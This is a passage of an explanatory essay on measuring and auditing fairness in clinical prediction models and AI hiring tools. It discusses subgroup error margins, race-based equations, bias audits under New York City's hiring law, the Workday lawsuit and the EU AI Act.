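A hospital that tests a model on its own patients may have too few in a subgroup to measure sensitivity precisely. Suppose a subgroup has 40 ill patients and the model identifies 32 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or about 6.3 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 12 points. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%.

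Halving the margin of error takes four times as many ill patients. If 5% of a subgroup is ill, a hospital needs 800 patients from that subgroup to get 40 ill ones and 3,200 to get 160. Few hospitals have that many patients in a group such as Black women over 80. Matos and colleagues found that researchers rarely report margins of error for fairness metrics.

Anterior is one company that did report them. It sells software for *prior authorization*, in which an insurer checks that a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay. The software reads a patient's records and the insurer's guideline, then recommends either approval or review by a person. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) evaluated the software on 7,166 cases in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*. All three work for Anterior, so this is a vendor's assessment of its own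 product.

Selvaraj and colleagues compared the software's error rate across patient groups, counting an error whenever it disagreed with the nurses who reviewed the same case. They rejected equal approval rates as a goal because medical needs and guidelines differ by age and sex. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the gaps by age and income were equally small. Only 920 cases had usable data on race. In those, the error rate was 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, but after adjustment for the guideline, the margin of error was about five percentage points either way. The researchers rightly call the result for race inconclusive.

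The reassuring results are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. The company decided in advance to treat gaps of up to five percentage points as negligible. With error rates near 6%, one group's rate could be almost twice another's and stay within that limit. The error rate also combines wrongful approvals with unnecessary reviews, and only the reviews delay a patient's care. Women and men could have the same error rate even if the software mostly made wrongful approvals for one group and mostly ordered unnecessary reviews for the other.

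It was reasonable to reject equal approval rates as a measure of fairness, since a guideline for a prostate treatment will never lead to equal approval rates for men and women. But the alternative measure counts the software's errors by comparing its decisions with the nurses', which assumes the nurses were correct. If they were stricter with one group, software that copied them would be counted as having no errors.

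### What a gap costs patients

A difference in sensitivity does not show how much good a model does for each group. *Net benefit*, the clinical utility metric that Matos and colleagues recommend, combines correct flags and false alarms:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among *n* patients, and *t* is the risk threshold. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 10% is willing to treat nine healthy people to reach one who is ill, so each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

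Suppose a model with this threshold is used on 1,000 patients in each of two groups. It raises 180 false alarms in each group and correctly flags 80 ill patients in the first and 40 in the second. The net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18/9 = 0.06 in the first group and 0.04 − 0.18/9 = 0.02 in the second. This is equivalent to finding 60 ill patients per 1,000 in the first group and 20 per 1,000 in the second, with no false alarms.

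Whether this gap is unfair depends on how many patients in the second group were ill.

| Per 1,000 patients | First group | Second group, if 50 are ill | Second group, if 100 are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Ill patients missed | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Net benefit | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Net benefit of a perfect model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

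If 50 people in the second group were ill, the model works about equally well for both groups, and the second benefits less mainly because fewer of its members need treatment. If 100 were ill, the model misses 60 of them. Using it is still better than treating nobody or treating everybody, which both have a net benefit of zero in that case. A rule that every group must gain from a model would therefore approve this model.

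Matos and colleagues warn that groups that benefit less from a model initially may also be the first to lose out as it ages. They cite a ten-year study of US veterans' hospitals, in which the accuracy of a model that predicted pneumonia after surgery declined more for Black patients than for white patients.

### Race as an input

Some clinical equations explicitly include race. The best-known example estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A widely used US equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher average creatinine levels than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

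The multiplier could delay treatment. If a white patient's estimate was 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood result got 20.9. US patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower, so only the white patient would qualify. In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organizations recommended a new equation without race.

Removing race changed the errors without eliminating them. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, reported in 2021 that the old one overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimated Black patients' kidney function by 3.6 units and overestimated other patients' by 3.9. A lower estimate can get a patient to a specialist or onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose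 or turn down a potential kidney donor.

The case for removing race from a model is that race is a social category and a crude stand-in for biology. A race multiplier applies a group average to every member, including people of mixed ancestry, and may let old prejudices influence treatment. The case against removal is that some groups have different risks even when their recorded features match (an outcome shift). A model that leaves out group membership will then be miscalibrated for at least one group. Matos and colleagues describe a British study of diabetes risk in 477,558 people, in which including ethnicity increased the net benefit for Asian and Black participants.

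The best solution is often to measure whatever race was used as a proxy for. Inker and colleagues found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the equation without race more accurate and reduced the difference between racial groups.

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examined how removing race from a model affects patients' outcomes. The study used UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk that a young child with a fever has a urinary tract infection. If the risk is at least 2%, UTICalc recommends collecting urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The first version used race and gave Black children lower scores. The 2022 version replaced race with the duration of the fever and any earlier infections.

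In a test on 292 children, the new version reduced the racial gap in sensitivity from 44 to 14 percentage points, although both figures are very imprecise. Compared with the old version, it added a catheter recommendation for 27 Black children and dropped it for 7. Among the other children, it added the recommendation for 8 and dropped it for 35.

The researchers then built a decision tree that covered the catheter, the urine test, antibiotics and the chance that antibiotics would fail. They gave each path a utility between 0 and 1 and averaged the utilities, weighted by probability. Average expected utility was 0.950 with both versions. The racial gap in utility fell from 0.015 to 0.007, a change that could easily be due to chance. Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions did not produce fairer outcomes.

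The general point is sound, but the evidence for it is limited. A drop by half may still be real even if it is not statistically significant in a small sample. The utilities came from medical bills, so a missed infection counted mainly as another $900 emergency visit, and a child's pain or lasting kidney damage was not weighed separately. The calculation also used the calculator's own risk estimates. If the old version underestimated Black children's risk, it would also have underestimated the harm of leaving them untested. Repeating the calculation with recalibrated scores changed average utility little, which reduces this concern. The new version also added two features when it dropped race, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing race.

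### Making care worse for one group

A hospital can equalize a model's error rates by harming the group the model serves better, which philosophers call *leveling down*. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 ill patients in one group and 75 of 100 in another. If the hospital randomly ignored one in six of the model's flags in the first group, the rates would be equal, but fifteen more ill patients would go untreated and nobody in the second group would benefit.

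Fairness methods can unintentionally worsen a model's results for one group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues explain that setting a different threshold for each group can equalize both error rates only if some combination of sensitivity and false positive rate is achievable in both groups. If no such combination exists, the developer has to make some decisions at random, which worsens the results for the group that the model serves better. They doubt that this is ethical in medicine, where some groups are harder to diagnose than others.

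The hospital could instead lower the threshold for the second group until it finds 90 of those patients too. This helps the patients the model was missing, but it exposes more healthy people in that group to unnecessary tests. The hospital must also know each patient's group and set reliable thresholds for small groups.

Matos and colleagues prefer to set a minimum acceptable performance for every group. If the minimum sensitivity were 85%, the hospital would have to improve the model for the second group or stop using it for that group. Making the first group's care worse would not help the hospital meet the minimum. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and two groups can both meet it while one still gets better care.

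The objection to leveling down is weaker when patients compete for the same treatment. If a program has 100 places, each flag the hospital ignores in the first group can free a place for someone in the second. This then moves care from one group to the other, and whether that is fair depends on who needs the places more.

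## What a passed audit establishes

When a company announces that its software has passed a bias audit, the claim can sound like a guarantee that the software treats people fairly. In fact, an audit might support any of four separate claims:

- *Even results*: the system selects people from different groups, or makes mistakes about them, at similar rates.
- *Validity*: the scores predict what the vendor says they predict, such as who will do a job well.
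- *A fair final decision*: the people who read the scores act on them fairly.
- *A way to contest the decision*: someone who objects can learn the reasons, correct the record and reach a person with the power to change the result.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A hiring lottery has even results but no validity. A valid and even tool can still lead to unfair decisions if managers follow its recommendations for one group and ignore them for another. A good appeals process can correct an invalid tool's mistakes one at a time, but the tool will keep making them.

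### A passing audit from 2026

Eightfold sells software that rates how well applicants match a job, from zero to five stars. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) presents an audit that BABL AI signed in March 2026 under New York City's law on hiring software. The share of applicants who scored at or above the overall median was 62.8% for women and 60.5% for men, and by race it ranged from 63.0% for Asian applicants to 67.2% for Hispanic applicants. The lowest impact ratio for any combination of sex and race was 0.88, above the four-fifths limit of 0.80.

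However, these results leave out most applicants. The calculation for race covers 15.5 million records and excludes another 85.6 million because the applicant's race was unknown. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a formula for how much missing data could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom scored above the cut-off, and *x* applicants did not state their race. The group's true rate must then lie between

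*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

For Eightfold's Black applicants, these limits are 2% and 99%. They rest on the extreme assumption that everyone who did not state a race was Black, but a milder assumption could also change the result. Suppose 15% of Black applicants stated their race, and only 50% of the others reached the median, compared with 64.8% of those who did. The rate for all Black applicants would then be 52%. If the rate for Hispanic applicants stayed at 67.2%, the impact ratio would be 0.78, below the threshold. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published figures cannot rule it out.

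In every group, more than 60% of scores reached the overall median. This may be because half-star ratings produce many ties at the median, or because applicants who state their race and sex score higher than those who do not. In the second case, their scores are a poor guide to everyone else's.

Gerchick and colleagues point out that the median is also an unrealistic cut-off, because employers choose their own. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups score at least three stars, but 100 in the first group and 50 in the second score five. The impact ratio is 1 with a three-star cut-off but 0.5 for an employer that interviews only five-star applicants. Eightfold's page also gives no results for individual jobs or employers, and pooling hid most of the disparities at pymetrics.

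Eightfold ran the statistical tests itself. BABL AI also passed the company's governance and risk assessment, after reviewing screenshots, meeting minutes and statements from staff. This review is evidence that Eightfold has a process for managing bias, but not that the process works. "Pass" is the auditor's own term, since the city's law sets no minimum ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found no "fail" among BABL AI's audits published up to November 2024, although companies may fix or withdraw a failing tool before publishing anything. Eightfold acknowledges that no audit can certify a model as free of bias. The published results don't show whether highly rated applicants did well in their jobs, whom employers hired, or whether a rejected applicant could appeal.

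### Even results from a useless tool

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning*, thinks that many hiring tools may not work at all. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) writes that their vendors have never, to his knowledge, let independent auditors test the tools' validity. Some tools judge applicants by how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Reporters in Germany tested Retorio, a program that assesses applicants from video, by digitally adding a bookshelf behind a candidate. The otherwise identical video got a much higher score.

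A tool like this could have a perfect impact ratio if a bookshelf raised everyone's score equally. Narayanan argues that it would still do harm, because applicants must perform for a machine that cannot judge them. Employers use such tools mostly for low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centers, so the harm falls mainly on poorer people, which a fairness test of one tool would not detect.

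A tool may be valid even if there is no independent evidence that it is, and comparing work experience with a job description is more obviously related to job performance than a balloon game is. To find out whether a tool is valid, an employer has to compare its scores with later performance, including that of some people the tool rejected. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports that most employers keep screening and performance records in separate systems, which makes this comparison difficult even for the people they hired.

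A valid tool can also have uneven results, like the program in the earlier hiring example that picked good workers but missed a larger share of capable Black applicants than of capable white ones. A tool can also make valid predictions of the wrong target, as the care management score did by predicting cost.

### What auditors can see from outside

An auditor who sees only what goes into a system and what comes out has *black-box access*. This is enough to compare selection rates or to rerun an application with a different name, but rarely enough to explain why the results differ. The table lists what auditors need to answer other questions.

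| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Do groups get recommendations equally often? | The system's decisions and each person's group |
| Does a different name change the score? | Permission to run invented cases |
| Why do the groups' scores differ? | The label, the training data and a way to test parts of the system separately |
| Do the scores predict performance? | Later outcomes, including those of some rejected people |
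| Do managers use the scores evenly? | Cut-offs, final decisions and records of overrides |
| Can people get mistakes corrected? | Records of complaints, response times and reversals |

Black-box tests can also miss problems because there are too many possible cases to test them all. Even a system with 20 yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 possible inputs. If it penalizes one rare combination, such as a career break followed by part-time work, an auditor who tries a few thousand cases may miss it. An auditor who can read the scoring formula may see the penalty at once.

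Vendors often resist such access to protect trade secrets. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that lawmakers consider a compromise called *de facto white-box access*, in which auditors run any test they like on the system remotely, without seeing the model's parameters. For a large neural network, this loses less than it might seem, because millions of parameters are hard to interpret. Knowing the label can matter more, as it did for Obermeyer's team. Answering the last two questions in the table requires the employer's records, however much access auditors have to the model.

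### When people follow a biased recommendation

Companies often say a person makes the final decision. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants only if reviewers notice and correct the tool's bias.

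Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether they do. The study's 528 participants, recruited online, had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with work histories of similar quality. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him. Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations the researchers had made up. Some recommendations favored neither group, and some moderately favored one, at rates based on the preferences of real language models. The most extreme included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

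Participants who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they took both white candidates, estimated from 1,526 decisions.

| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| No preference | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favors white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
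| Moderately favors non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The 90% is a share of decisions, not of the people selected, so about 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the equally qualified others got an interview, for an impact ratio of 0.58. Participants followed the recommendations whichever group they favored, so their own prejudice cannot explain the pattern. Experience with hiring made no clear difference, and even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose against a stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

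The experiment made it easy to follow the AI's recommendations. The candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation as a tiebreaker, and they were not hiring for their own company. Reviewers might resist more when one candidate is obviously better. But recruiters also make quick choices between similar candidates, and the experiment gives little reason to expect human review to remove a bias in those cases.

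People can choose more fairly under other conditions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching by hand, AI matching, and a combination of the two. Recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. This is consistent with the findings of Wilson and colleagues, whose participants had little time and saw the AI's choices before making their own.

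The way people use a tool can also produce unequal outcomes, even if the tool itself treats groups equally. Narayanan describes research by Megan Stevenson on Kentucky, where pretrial risk scores helped white defendants more than Black ones. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. An audit of the scores would have missed this, as with DUO's home visits.

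### What the rules require

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that the tool is being used. The audit covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so it leaves out age and disability. It does not have to test whether the tool predicts job performance, and the law does not require employers to act if the audit finds large gaps between groups. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one.

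The law applies only if a tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several may decide it is exempt. Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a score could still largely determine who gets an interview.

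Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. At least 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. A few used invented data, including randomly generated scores, which provide no information about the tool. Employers that published no audits may have been exempt or may have broken the law. They also have a reason not to publish, because a bad result could lead to a lawsuit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes researchers who suggest that lawyers may consider it less risky to ignore the law than to publish a bad result.

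The city has done little to change this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency has testified that it received few complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the agency. DLA Piper reports that the agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

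A court can examine more than a published ratio. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker over 40 who has a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its screening tools had rejected him more than 100 times. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* recounts that Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claim proceed. In May 2025, Lin allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Workday argued that federal age law does not protect applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that Workday could cite two federal appeals courts in support, but Lin rejected the argument in March 2026.

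In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law go ahead but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, as The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate. If the plaintiffs prove a disparity, the defense may have to justify the screening, which would make the tools' validity relevant. But applicants cannot bring this kind of claim against a tool that is equally useless for every group.

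Private cases matter more now that federal agencies are withdrawing. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The agencies withdrew further during 2026, as described earlier. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips expects fewer federal cases of this type and more from states and private plaintiffs.

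A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act barred federally funded hospitals and insurers from discriminating through patient care decision tools. They had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that used race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Checking the inputs would not reveal a bias that comes from the label, as in the care management score. As federal requirements narrow, Runquist offers hospitals a checklist for buying tools and sample clauses for their contracts with vendors.

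The European Union's AI Act addresses more of the four claims, but its main duties do not apply yet. It treats hiring, lending and welfare systems, among others, as high-risk. Developers of such a system will have to check their data for bias, test the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it, including by staying aware that they may rely too much on its output. Some institutions that use the system will also have to assess its effect on people's rights. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) objects that the Act encourages these institutions to involve affected groups only "where appropriate".

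An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for systems such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives both dates. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and later delete it. This removes one legal obstacle for European auditors, but they still lack the data where nobody collected it.

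| | Even results | Validity | Final human decision | Contesting a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's law | Yearly audit, with no pass mark | Not tested | Not tested | Notice, with no right to an alternative |
| US disparate impact law | A gap can start a case | The employer may have to justify the practice | A case can cover the whole process | A lawsuit |
| EU AI Act, once in effect | Developers must check data for bias | Developers must test accuracy | People must be able to oversee the system | A right to an explanation |

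### Whether fairness metrics ask the wrong question

Narayanan argues that a fairness metric describes an algorithm, while the harm comes from the institution that uses the algorithm. Most metrics also compare groups with each other and do not measure what an institution owes each person. Even if ProPublica had found equal error rates in COMPAS, courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not committed, and the equal rates would not have shown that this was just.

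In another study that Narayanan cites, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment can identify people who meet that standard. If they are right, a court that equalized its error rates would still detain people without justification, but more evenly.

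According to Narayanan, disparities are often symptoms of a broken institution, such as a hiring process that cannot identify good workers. In other cases, people have no effective way to appeal. Appeals require staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. Narayanan has found that vendors often promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

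Narayanan uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of missing protections. In the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using an automated risk system. The authority often demanded that parents repay a full year's benefits or more over small paperwork mistakes, which drove many families into debt. The government resigned over this in January 2021. Equal rates of false accusation across groups would not have helped a parent who could not get a false accusation withdrawn.

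The case involved discrimination as well as problems with appeals, so it supports the argument less clearly. The tax authority also used nationality in selecting people for checks, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. Parents could go to court, but for years the highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule. A formal right of appeal was therefore not enough while the rule was unjust.

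The best reply to Narayanan is that measured disparities have forced institutions to act. His own examples include Facebook changing its ad delivery, Amazon scrapping a résumé screener that was biased against women, and a British police force changing a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighborhoods. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these changes, but considers such successes rare.

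Other examples include the new label for the care management score and the Dutch government's compensation for DUO's checks. Narayanan uses Amazon's same-day delivery as an example of a dispute that no fairness metric can settle, because people disagree about how far a company must make up for past segregation. Yet within weeks of the 2016 investigation, Amazon announced that it would extend the service to excluded neighborhoods in Boston, New York and Chicago. The published gap created enough pressure to change the policy, although no one had resolved that disagreement.

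A disparity can also reveal that a score is a poor measure of what it is meant to capture, as it did with the care management score. But a tool that fails every group equally, as a program that rewards bookshelves might, produces no disparity. Only a validity test would expose such a tool, and New York's law does not require one.
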